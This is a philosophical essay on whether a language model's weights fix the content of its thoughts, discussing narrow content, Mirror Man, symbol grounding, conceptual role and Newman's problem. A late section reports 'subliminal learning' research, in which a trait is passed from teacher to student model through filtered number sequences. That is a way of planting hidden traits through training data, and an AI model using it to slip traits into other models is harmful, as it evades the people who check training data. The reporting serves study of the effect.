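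A model that always gave way to an insistent user would resemble this thinker. Chalmers could appeal to whether the model ought to give way, but that brings back the problem of idealisation. Ramsey intensions are a better defence, because they don't require anything to be a priori. A complete scenario already includes everything its experts say, so they have no further testimony to give.

### A second meaning, or an account of the first?

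Stalnaker uses two-dimensional tables himself, but he doesn't think they show that a thought has two meanings. He reads each row as giving the one meaning the words would have if the world were a certain way, and the whole table as describing how words get their meanings from the facts around them. Similarly, a list of who would become mayor under each possible vote count describes how a town gets its mayor, but doesn't imply that the town has two mayors.

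A table compiled this way is a poor guide to what is a priori. In an example of Stephen Yablo's that Ball discusses, even "sisters are siblings" comes out false in a world where "sibling" means "number". Epistemic intensions avoid this result because they depend on how we actually use the word.

This separates epistemic intensions from Stalnaker's tables, but as Ball points out, they deserve attention only if they help explain something. Ball illustrates the kind of explanation Chalmers has in mind with a game show, where a contestant wins by naming a bright object that is visible in the evening sky. Hammurabi and Shammurabi both believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening. Hammurabi also believes that Hesperus is bright, so he names it and wins. Shammurabi believes only that Phosphorus is bright, and he loses. Both men have beliefs about the brightness and visibility of Venus, so we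 can't explain the result just by saying which planet their beliefs are about. Epistemic intensions help because in a scenario where the names pick out different planets, Shammurabi's two beliefs could be true even if no single object were both bright and visible in the evening.

Stalnaker can also explain this by saying that Shammurabi doesn't know whether his two names come from one planet or from two. For a person, it is hard to find evidence that favours either explanation. In a network, we could tell them apart. An engineer who knew where the training text came from could make a table of what the network's words would have meant if people had written the same text about other things. The table would be correct even if the network never responded to any supposition about its words, but it would then describe only where the meanings came from. Suppose instead that the network draws the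 conclusion Shammurabi missed when we tell it that the two names belong to one planet, and doesn't draw it when we tell it that they belong to two. The network's own reasoning would then follow the pattern in the table, and we could use that pattern to predict the network's answers.

Stalnaker might take these answers as evidence of the network's beliefs about names, and say that such beliefs depend on its surroundings as much as any others do. To show he was wrong, we would need to describe the suppositions in neutral terms, which is hardest for a network that has learned every word from text.

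### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's main argument relies on their condition that a thought's content should yield the truth value the thought actually has. Specifying a possible world isn't enough to determine that truth value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Varnsen and his double sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250", but only Varnsen is right.

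Nor is it enough to specify the world and the thinker. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne imagine Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats itself endlessly. She has matching thoughts at different times, and some are true while others are false. A model with frozen weights is in a similar position. Suppose someone types "It's raining here today" in a new conversation on Monday and again on Tuesday. The model goes through the same states both times, but its judgement may be true only on Monday. (The two runs do differ in their order, which is one reason to imagine an endless loop, but the order makes no difference within either run.)

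Chalmers' centred worlds mark a thinker and a time, so they can deal with these cases. The case of Mirror Man is meant to show that they are still not enough. Mirror Man's brain is perfectly symmetrical. He sees the philosopher Kit Fine on his right and an exact wax copy of Fine on his left, and each half of his brain produces the thought "that is human". The two thoughts are qualitatively identical, so any narrow assignment must give them the same content. They also share a world, a thinker and a time, but only one of them is true.

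We could also make truth relative to a location, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne give further counterexamples to that. Making truth relative to the thought itself would avoid all of the counterexamples. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018, *Truth-conditionality*) consider this commitment to unusual parameters a particularly radical form of relativism.

### One thinker or two?

Suppose the users in Ardley and Benfold send their identical prompts about Kit Lee at the same moment, and one machine processes both in a single batch. Only Ardley's Lee used to teach. One set of weights produces two matching judgements at once, and only the one about Ardley's Lee is true. This looks like a real case of Mirror Man, provided that a single thinker makes both judgements.

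*In Defence of Narrow Content* (Hattiangadi 2019) calls the argument from Mirror Man a powerful challenge but replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Mirror Man's two hemispheres are in effect two agents. *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content* (Jerzak 2020) similarly asks what makes him one agent rather than a pair of conjoined twins. This is a good reply for the two conversations because no information passes between them. If the Benfold user adds a sentence, the output in Ardley stays the same, apart from rounding. Chalmers' view that users talk to an entity tied to a single conversation also implies that there are two thinkers. We can centre a world on one conversation, as we would on Varnsen or his double, and each judgement gets the right truth value.

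An engineer could build something closer to Mirror Man. In one such case, a museum's security system runs one model on the images from two cameras at once to count the people at the door. Kit Fine stands in front of one camera and his wax copy in front of the other, and the two images match in every pixel. Both runs contribute to one decision, so it is natural to treat the system as a single agent. It judges that each figure is human, but only its judgment about Fine is true.

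Jerzak and Chalmers have also suggested that Mirror Man's thoughts are not duplicates, because one is on the left and the other is on the right. Jerzak imagines a glove in a Paris vault that sets the standard for "left". If a thought's content depended only on its internal profile and on which side it was on, relative to that glove, this would support externalism very little. But the two camera runs are not mirror images, so they don't differ in this way. The program may number the cameras, but if it only adds up the results, the numbering doesn't affect those results.

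*Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation* (2022) suggests that an internalist should deny that such pairs of thoughts differ in truth value. This is hard to accept in the case of the two mayors, since one of the welcomes could praise a teaching career that never happened.

### Content for whole agents

Jerzak doubts that the argument should be about individual thoughts. It requires us to identify a thought in one half of a brain before asking what its content is. Stalnaker thought that we often can't identify a belief without mentioning its content, and that we attribute beliefs to a whole agent to explain what it does. On this approach, the museum's system might just represent that there are two people at the door. That representation is false, and there would be no pair of inner judgements with different truth values to explain.

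Byrne also prefers to assign contents to whole agents, but thinks this makes things worse for internalists. In Byrne's view, Mirror Man is still a counterexample, and if there are no thoughts inside him, we can't avoid the problem by making truth relative to thoughts. In *Reply to Byrne*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021) maintain that individual thoughts suit the usual aims of internalism better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, they also describe a way of assigning contents to agents on which Mirror Man would not threaten internalism.

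### Truth relative to a thought

Someone who wants to keep contents for inner states, as researchers who study activations do, could accept that a content is true or false only relative to a particular thought. Chalmers gives the example "the thinker of this very thought is human", whose truth depends on which thought we are evaluating. Similarly, each run in the museum could have the content that whatever produced this image is human, which is true for one image and false for the other.

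Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that narrow content then becomes too easy to find. We could give every thought the same content, one that is true relative to a thought and a world if the thought is true in that world. Bourget and Mendelovici's requirement that a thinker represent the assigned content would exclude this shared content. In *Galacticism, thought-relativism, quasi-internalism* (2020), Speaks considers other ways to develop the view.

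Inference raises a further difficulty. Suppose each run in the museum also produces the judgement "that is holding a ticket". The system can safely infer that a human is holding a ticket if "that is human" and "that is holding a ticket" come from the same camera, but not if they come from different cameras, since they then concern different figures. Matching judgements from the two cameras have the same narrow content, so their contents can't explain which combinations are safe.

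Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suggest looking at relations between thoughts. They imagine four identical spheres at the corners of a square, with A joined to B and C joined to D. Each sphere is joined to exactly one other, so all four have the same profile, but A is joined to B and not to D. In the museum example, the corresponding relation holds between two judgements when they come from the same run. The relation is internal to the system, so any duplicate would have it too. They have reservations about explaining the facts by such relations, but think it more promising than explaining them by narrow content. For a network, the relation seems to be the right explanation, because the program keeps the runs separate whatever they represent.

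### Internalism without shared contents

Chalmers' other reply drops the requirement that exact duplicates share all their contents. Content might still depend only on what is inside a thinker, including the particular thoughts and experiences that occur there. Bourget and Mendelovici defend such a view. They suggest that Mirror Man thinks of one figure as the person who caused this experience and of the other as the person who caused that one. The two experiences are alike but are distinct events, so the thoughts can differ in content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Speaks argues that relativity to thoughts gives the right results about a priori knowledge only if it collapses into this weaker internalism.

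In *Quasi-internalism*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018) call the weaker view "quasi-internalism" and find it "rather unpromising". One of their worries is that it may be trivial. If no event could have occurred in any other possible world, no two possible thinkers could share all their inner events. The claim that thinkers who share all their inner events also share their contents would then be automatically true.

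Bourget and Mendelovici answer with the example of Tom Hanks's nose. We could define an object just like his nose except that it could not have differed in any respect, including its distance from every comet. Nobody could have that object on his face unless the rest of the universe were exactly as it is, so having it is not an intrinsic property. Objects like this therefore don't count as part of what is inside a thinker. This seems right, and it leaves the weaker internalism as a substantial claim.

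But the claim is little help to anyone who wants the weights alone to fix content, since many machines can hold the same weights. If the judgement about Kit Lee gets its content partly from the particular run in which it occurs, the weights don't determine that content, even together with the prompt. They determine only something like the rule that, in each run, the judgement concerns the mayor of whoever sent this message. Researchers who had studied one copy could apply the rule to another, but they would still need to know which run they were dealing with. The rule plays much the same role as Fodor's function from contexts to contents, except that it starts from a particular event inside the system.

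It is also unclear which events in a model would play the role that Bourget and Mendelovici give to experiences, since a model may not have any experiences. Activations could play it, but we would need to explain how an activation could represent itself, as an experience supposedly can when someone attends to it. If a company computed one reply on several machines, we would also have to decide which machines' activations belonged to the thinker.

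For these reasons, someone who hopes that weights can fix content does better to keep the original requirement that duplicates have the same content. On that view, the copies that serve Ardley and Benfold make judgements with the same content, and the truth of each judgement depends on which conversation is at the centre. In a system like the museum's, it also depends on which image the judgement is about.

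## Thinking without senses, and meaning from internal role

A network that learns only from text has never seen a colour or touched a tree, and some researchers conclude that it can't think or mean anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. On his view, the symbol "red" has a meaning only if it is causally connected to seeing red. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. If the other half are right, such a model has no thoughts that could have meanings, so its weights don't fix any.

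Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts the sceptics' argument like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

### The sense-thought thesis

Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. He calls a more careful version of it the sense-thought thesis, which holds that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. The thesis allows that someone who loses every sense can go on thinking. He counts a capacity as sensory if it involves input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation. This broad definition makes the thesis easier to defend, so a successful argument against it proves more.

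The thesis covers every possible thinker. A human born without any senses, including bodily ones, would very probably never learn to think, but this is weak evidence about other beings. Thomas Aquinas held that human thought depends on the senses and that angels think without them.

Because the thesis mentions the past, it implies that whether a system can think may depend on its history. Suppose engineers train a model with a camera and then permanently remove the camera. A random number generator produces the same weights for a second model, which never had a camera. If the camera gave the first model a sense, the thesis implies that the first model might think but its duplicate cannot. Chalmers notes a similar case involving people, and suggests that sceptics who dislike this result could instead require a present capacity, such as visual imagery, so that duplicates would not differ in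 whether they can think.

### Are pure thinkers possible?

A pure thinker, as Chalmers defines it, can think but has never been able to sense and has no imagery. The nearest historical example is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence fully grown in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they can't feel one another, and he still affirms that he exists. He isn't quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

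Chalmers imagines an AI system without any inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of this system, and Chalmers holds that what we can conceive of is possible unless something defeats the inference. A hidden essence of thinking might defeat it. If all thinking turned out to involve some process that needs the senses, the imagined system would be doing something that only resembles thinking.

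Chalmers considers several theories that might provide such a defeater. Each has a modest version that applies to some thoughts and a strong version that applies to all of them. Only the strong versions rule out pure thinkers.

Strong concept empiricism holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and recent reviews of the psychological evidence favour non-sensory representations in mathematics. Findings about people are weak evidence about machines. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who defends the strong view for humans, allows that AI systems might have concepts with no sensory basis.

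Putnam's and Burge's cases don't establish strong externalism, the view that every thought depends partly on the thinker's environment, since a thinker who defers to nobody could still think that two plus two is four.

The remaining candidates concern tools and bodies. According to the strong extended mind thesis, all thinking consists partly of active connections with things like notebooks. Chalmers and Andy Clark argued in 1998 that some thinking does, because a notebook can do the same job as memory in the head. But their argument assumes that other thinking needs no notebook. According to the strong embodied and enactive theses, all thinking depends on bodily processes or movement. Arithmetic may well require mental actions, but it is hard to see why it would require limbs.

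Chalmers admits that these arguments are quick and inconclusive. A sceptic can also object that the example assumes the point in dispute, which is whether ungrounded symbols could be about anything. We can easily imagine a machine whose symbols change in a way that matches a proof, but to imagine a thinker we have to suppose that the symbols are about numbers. It may also matter that Chalmers pictures his pure thinkers as conscious, although he says the argument doesn't require it. So he has shown that sceptics need an argument for their premise, but a defender of pure thinkers still has to explain where the content comes from.

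### What a pure thinker could think about

A pure thinker could plausibly have logical and mathematical concepts, along with "I", "think", "object", "cause", "law" and "truth". It is hard to invent a Twin Earth story for any of these concepts, or to see why having them would require senses. The thinker could use them to think about more than itself, for example by supposing that something else causes its thoughts, or that the world contains certain quantities related by certain laws. If it could also observe its own thinking, it might develop a limited science of what it thinks and why.

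A thinker without senses could not fully grasp "red". Chalmers compares it to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It would have the same trouble with "painful" and "loud", and perhaps with "walking". It could describe space mathematically without knowing what it is like to perceive space. It couldn't think "that" about a thing in front of it. Nor could it think of Barack Obama or water as we do, since those concepts seem to require a connection with the man and the liquid. At best, it could think of whoever or whatever fits some abstract description. Chalmers concludes that its picture of everything except minds would be largely structural.

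### A thinker that reads and writes

Language models do have inputs, so Chalmers adds language to get what he calls a pure thinker/talker. It understands text and replies to it, but receives the words in digital form rather than seeing or hearing them.

After reading that Obama was president from 2009 and came from Hawaii, the thinker/talker could begin to think about Obama, much as people come to think about strangers they read about in newspapers. The writers used the name partly because of Obama himself, so the text supplies the missing causal connection. If a user pointed to someone and typed "that person is hungry", the thinker/talker could even rely on the user's "that" to reply about the same person. Its understanding of "red" would still be like Mary's.

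Chalmers then imagines two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. Each receives and produces the word "water" and has corresponding thoughts. The one on Earth refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. So according to the reply to the sceptics, a system without senses can refer, but its reference is broad and comes from the people who wrote the text.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds a similar result absurd. Some externalists hold that a model's words refer only after training on human feedback. Suppose a model is already so good that this training changes none of its weights. The words of a copy that went through the training would refer, while those of an identical copy that skipped it would not. This is odd, but externalists accept that history can make such a difference, just as it can make one of two indistinguishable paintings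 a forgery. The case gives us a reason to want some content that both copies share, but it doesn't show that this content is reference.

Chalmers concludes only that a lack of senses does not by itself prevent a model from thinking or referring. He doesn't claim that any actual model thinks, and a critic could still argue that thought requires biology, consciousness or an intention to communicate.

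He also doubts that text-only models completely lack senses. An image file is a list of numbers, which someone could convert into text and give to such a model. Chalmers is inclined to count processing that text as a sort of sensing, though he leaves the question open. An internalist should agree with him up to a point, because a model that receives exactly the same tokens once from a camera and once from a typist has the same internal states both times. Its narrow content must then be the same too, whether or not we call it visual.

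### The rules for "and"

When a pure thinker judges that there are infinitely many primes, nothing it has seen or touched makes the judgement about numbers. Conceptual role semantics is the natural place to look for an explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, theories of this kind find the meaning of an item in what someone does with it, and not in what it is made of. The standard example, which Chalmers discusses in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, is a mental symbol for "and". A symbol has this meaning if a thinker uses it as follows:

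- Having accepted P and accepted Q, accept "P and Q".
- Having accepted "P and Q", accept P.
- Having accepted "P and Q", accept Q.

If these rules never lead from truth to falsehood, they determine when "P and Q" is true. By the first rule, it is true when P and Q are both true. If P is false, "P and Q" must also be false, since otherwise the second rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. The third rule gives the same result when Q is false.

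Not every set of rules works this way. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets a thinker infer "P tonk Q" from P, and then Q from "P tonk Q". Anyone who followed these rules could infer any claim from any other. Chalmers thinks nobody could have such a concept. But engineers could presumably train a network to use the word "tonk" this way, so a symbol can have a stable pattern of use without expressing a concept.

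A role is narrow only if it consists of connections among internal states. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend Robert Brandom's inferentialism for language models, but on his account roles depend on norms among language users. The same internal state could therefore differ in meaning between two copies of a model in communities with different norms.

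### Holism, and whether a role is content

Ned Block, a leading defender of conceptual role semantics, worried about holism, the view that everything a thinker would infer affects what each concept means. Someone who hears that a man is a bachelor may infer that he is unmarried and that he is untidy. If both inferences count, people who disagree about whether bachelors are untidy have different concepts of a bachelor. For a network, one more training step would change the meaning of every word, which is as unhelpful as saying that rounding a weight changes them all.

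Chalmers avoids this by counting only a priori inferences, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". As with "vixen", it is hard to pick these out without already knowing what the concepts mean. Chalmers considers this the most serious objection to his account. He considers a suggestion from Quine that they are the inferences a thinker never gives up, but a model might also never give up the claim that Paris is the capital of France, which nobody knows a priori.

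Block also worried that a role may not be a content at all. A role links one internal state to others, while a content is a way things could be, which the world may or may not match. Chalmers says that Block, Hartry Field and Gilbert Harman treated conceptual role and truth conditions as separate kinds of content and did not try to derive one from the other. Even if we call a role "content", without truth conditions it couldn't explain why a tourist who trusted a model's advice about the Eiffel Tower ended up in the wrong city.

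### Three verdicts on language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think models already have much of what matters for meaning. They use the example of postage stamps. A country could make its stamps out of glass, make them larger than a house, or track them entirely online, and we would still recognise them as stamps because people would pay for them to have letters delivered. So what we know about stamps is mainly how they relate to payment, letters and delivery, and a model can learn those relations from text. They add that we can't determine a model's meanings from its architecture or training data, only from how its internal states relate to one another. This is close to saying that the weights determine meaning, but Piantadosi and Hill also treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, and reference may not be internal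 to the model.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) grants that models have systematic relations among their representations, but objects to equating these relations with meaning, since human concepts also rest on bodily experience and shared norms. The point about bodily experience is stronger for the concept "wet" than for "prime number".

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, are internalists too, yet they reach nearly the opposite verdict. They treat words as instructions to the brain's systems for thinking, planning and reasoning. In one of their examples, John and James are hunting each other. We can truly say that John chased James with athleticism but no skill, and that James chased John with skill but no athleticism. Baggio and Murphy argue that no event out in the world could be both skilful and unskilful, so the sentences must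 owe their meanings to how we conceive of the hunt. (An externalist could say that there were two chases.)

Baggio and Murphy deny that models have meanings of this sort, because models lack the cognitive systems that words instruct. But an activation in one layer does affect what later layers do, and models have become much better at planning and reasoning since GPT-4, from which Baggio and Murphy drew their examples. They would have to say what a system must do to count as one that words instruct, apart from being part of a brain.

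Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that internal role isn't enough to give a symbol meaning, even for "and". They grant that the three rules give the meaning of "and" and that models obey them. But P and Q are only blanks in those rules, and a symbol that joins them means "and" only if whatever fills the blanks already means that something is so. An electronic AND gate produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, but those inputs needn't mean anything, since the gate might just be controlling a lamp. The gate's behaviour also fits "or" as well as it fits "and". It computes "P and Q" if high voltage stands for "true", but "P or Q" if high voltage stands for "false", because the output is then false only when both inputs are false.

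This is a good argument that "and" can't get its meaning on its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need further arguments to show that nothing else in a model has meaning either, and one of these is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it names an animal or a piece of sports equipment. That is true of the row of numbers the model first looks up, but later layers change the row to suit the surrounding words. A defender of conceptual role could therefore try to interpret all of a network's states together, so that "and" and the thoughts it joins get their contents at the same time, but far too many interpretations will fit.

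### Newman's problem

Suppose a pure thinker has concepts a, b and c, and a concept R of some relation. It makes three judgements, and infers the last from the other two. Here are two ways to interpret them:

| Judgement | A sensible interpretation | An arbitrary one |
|---|---|---|
| a bears R to b | Ardley is upstream of Benfold | The Moon glorps a certain teaspoon |
| b bears R to c | Benfold is upstream of Oldport | The teaspoon glorps Beethoven |
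| a bears R to c | Ardley is upstream of Oldport | The Moon glorps Beethoven |

"Glorps" is an invented word for a relation that holds in these three cases and no others. If the towns lie along a river in that order, both interpretations make every judgement true, and both make the inference a good one. Any three things would have done as well. Let f assign a different thing to each concept, in any way at all, and define a relation R′ by the rule

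f(x) bears R′ to f(y) exactly when the thinker judges that x bears R to y.

All the judgements are then true of R′. Even if we knew the concepts stood for the three towns, we could match them up in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, each with a suitable relation.

The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that if we know only that some relations with a certain structure hold among a group of things, we have learned from experience only how many things there are. Similarly, a pure thinker's hypothesis that some relation puts three things in order is true in every scenario with at least three things, so its epistemic intension excludes almost nothing. Finding the same structure in many different models wouldn't help, because the Moon, the teaspoon and Beethoven would fit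 that structure too.

### Which replies stay inside the thinker?

Glorping is hardly a real relation, so one reply is to allow only privileged relations. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers examines David Lewis's version of this reply, which favours natural properties. The most extreme form would let naturalness overrule speakers, so that "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle whatever anyone thought about its borders. Chalmers finds this unbelievable. He points out that when naturalness does seem to matter, speakers' own judgements reflect it. For example, people who learn the facts about gold and fool's gold judge that only the element is gold.

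A thinker could therefore have the concept of a *natural* relation with a certain pattern, and duplicates would share it. If naturalness is also an independent rule for breaking ties, duplicates still share their contents, though not because of the weights alone. Naturalness won't break every tie, because "older than" among three stars and "heavier than" among three stones both fit the pattern in the table and are both reasonably natural. More judgements would exclude some alternatives, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

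The pure thinker also has the concept of a cause, which rules out many interpretations, such as one on which the Moon caused a teaspoon and the teaspoon caused Beethoven. But "cause" needs a content too, and if that content comes only from its place in a pattern, we can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. Chalmers suggests that logical, mathematical and causal concepts may get their contents from very general patterns of inference, perhaps supplemented by naturalness or by norms of good reasoning, but he says he doesn't have the details.

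For colour, space, "I" and "now", Chalmers appeals to acquaintance, a direct awareness that probably depends on conscious experience. Someone who can see red doesn't need to pick it out by its place in a structure. This reply keeps meaning internal if experience is internal, but like Loar's appeal to experience, it helps little with a text-only model. Chalmers also doubts that internal role could replace acquaintance, because we can conceive of two people who behave identically but whose colour experiences are swapped.

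Another reply is that a correspondence counts only if the system uses it. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) suggests this about the distances between a model's representations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, develops the idea using place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. The rat may use this pattern to find a short route, and its success depends on how well the pattern matches the place it is in. That match depends partly on the rat's surroundings, so if an identical brain used the same pattern in a different maze, the cells could represent different locations.

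Williams describes a 2021 study in which words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations in three text-only language models, though the match with actual colours was modest. The activations may match the colours only because they match the way people write about colours. If a model's only task is to predict text, that match with the writing could be enough to explain its success. Williams still thinks that text-only models might turn out to represent the world, and that researchers could find evidence that they do.

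Finally, a causal theorist could say that the thinker's concept a stands for Ardley because the causal chain that produced it starts with the town. This excludes the Moon as the referent, but it makes the content broad. Lewis instead puts the causal connection into the thinker's own conception, so that the thinker thinks of water as whatever is ultimately responsible for people's use of "water". Chalmers' twins could share this conception and still refer to different liquids. But they share a definite content only if something inside them, or some rule that applies to every thinker, makes their word "cause" mean cause.

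## Distilled, merged and independently trained networks

A copied network has the same training history and weights as the original, so we can't use copies to test whether a network's history matters to what its states mean. That test requires networks that are similar internally but have different histories. Engineers produce rough examples when they train one network on another's outputs, average the weights of two networks, or train the same design twice. These methods rarely if ever produce an exact duplicate, and each produces a different kind of similarity.

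### Distillation

In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to give the same outputs as another, the teacher. The simplest way is to have the teacher write a lot of text and train the student to predict it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also use a richer method. The student continues the openings of some documents, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. They measure the remaining gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a sum over every possible token t:

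D = Σ p_student(t) · log(p_student(t) / p_teacher(t)).

Suppose the only options are "Paris" and "Rome". If the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.8 and 0.2, then D = 0.8·log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. D is zero only if the probabilities match.

Distillation therefore aims to make the student's outputs match the teacher's. The student often has fewer weights than the teacher, and then their weights can't match. Their activations need not match either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show for simple two-layer networks that two networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar ones. In networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights, representations are much less free to vary independently of the function.

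### A preference for cats, passed on in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can pass on more than the training text seems to contain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student often becomes more likely to mention cats when asked for its favourite animal.

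Cloud and colleagues found this mainly when the teacher and student had the same starting weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When the researchers reversed the student's shift, over half the effect disappeared. A direction from OLMo, an open model, made numbers written by another model, Qwen, harder to predict. This would explain why the trait did not seem to pass between different models.

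Tang and colleagues later showed that it can pass between them, though usually weakly. They counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did:

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 |
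| Order of the training text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither, and their architectures differ | 14% | 2.5 |

All these counts were far above chance, but the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often needed long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student to favour wolves, and it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the opening instruction used in training, but in 12.9% without it.

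The shared starting weights help only because they leave the student with weights like the teacher's. A student that got those weights from a random number generator would respond to the numbers in the same way, so the effect isn't evidence that history matters, even though sharing a start is a fact about the past. The numbers also don't give the student its concept of a cat, which it already had from ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with animal-loving teachers don't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept of the animal.

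### Averaging two networks

The simplest way to merge two networks of the same architecture is to average each pair of corresponding weights:

w_merged = (w_A + w_B) / 2.

Merging works best when both parents started as copies of one model and were then trained on different tasks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the merged network can keep some of each parent's abilities. It adds that even networks with different starting weights may end up with compatible weights once their hidden units are put in the same order.

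The order of the hidden units matters when we merge networks by averaging their weights and biases. For example, swapping the two hidden units of a small network that outputs 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, 1 − x) gives a second network that computes the same function. If we average the two networks, each hidden unit gets an input weight of 0, a bias of 0.5 and an output weight of 2.5. The merged network then outputs 2.5 for every x, although both parents output 4 at x = 2. If we undo the swap before averaging, we get the original network.

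A merged network's weights normally match neither parent's, so it isn't a duplicate of either. Its capabilities resemble theirs, though sometimes only partly.

### Training the same design twice

Engineers can also train the same design twice with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and often the order of the training text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the outputs of five such models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is, then less alike as they began to use context, even though they were all getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did.

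The models agreed most on function words such as "the", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words they ended up less alike than before training, because untrained models give every token almost the same probability and so agree with each other. The models therefore agreed least on the kinds of words that philosophers usually ask about, such as "elm" and "arthritis".

To compare two networks internally, we need a measure that ignores arbitrary differences in how they arrange their activations. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.8, 0.6) and a car as (0, 1), and a second represents them as (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The second set is the first rotated by a quarter turn. Multiplying the matching numbers for the cat and the dog and adding the results gives 0.8 in both networks. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the dog and the car, and 0 for the cat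 and the car, again in both. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that small language models with different seeds learn the same features in this sense, though not the same directions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale structure in four models with different seeds, but a cluster of spacing tokens split off in only two of them.

Another method, stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. If the combination works, the two networks' activations are compatible. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that stitching can also succeed between networks trained to rely on different visual cues. A network that recognises lemons by colour and one that recognises them by shape might therefore be stitched together successfully, although their states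 arguably differ in content.

### Do capable networks converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each pair, they found the caption's k nearest neighbours in the language model and the picture's k nearest neighbours in the vision model, and calculated what share of these neighbours matched. If k is 10 and two of the picture's neighbours match two of the caption's, the score is 0.2. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

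*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) weakened the case by showing that some similarity measures rise with a network's size even when the networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, the researchers measured how high the scores went when captions were paired with the wrong pictures. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on CKA, a popular measure, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure based on shared neighbours.

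Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the use of nearest neighbours to compare models. Among only 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have the same neighbours as its caption because there is nothing closer. Among more items, the picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model might be cars in the same pose, while the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model might be about the same type of car in any pose. When the number of items was increased to 15 million, agreement between pictures and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs of language models or of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. So text and pictures seem to produce similar broad categories, but with different arrangements inside them.

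Networks that all process text can match much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a passage into a row of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a translator between two such models on a million embeddings from each, but these came from different passages, so there were no matched pairs to learn from. Instead, training required translated embeddings to resemble genuine ones, to return to the original when translated back, and to keep the same distances from each other. The researchers then translated the embedding of a new passage and looked for the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings. The nearest was the right one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of text-only models. With CLIP, which was also trained on images, the figure ranged from 0% to 72%.

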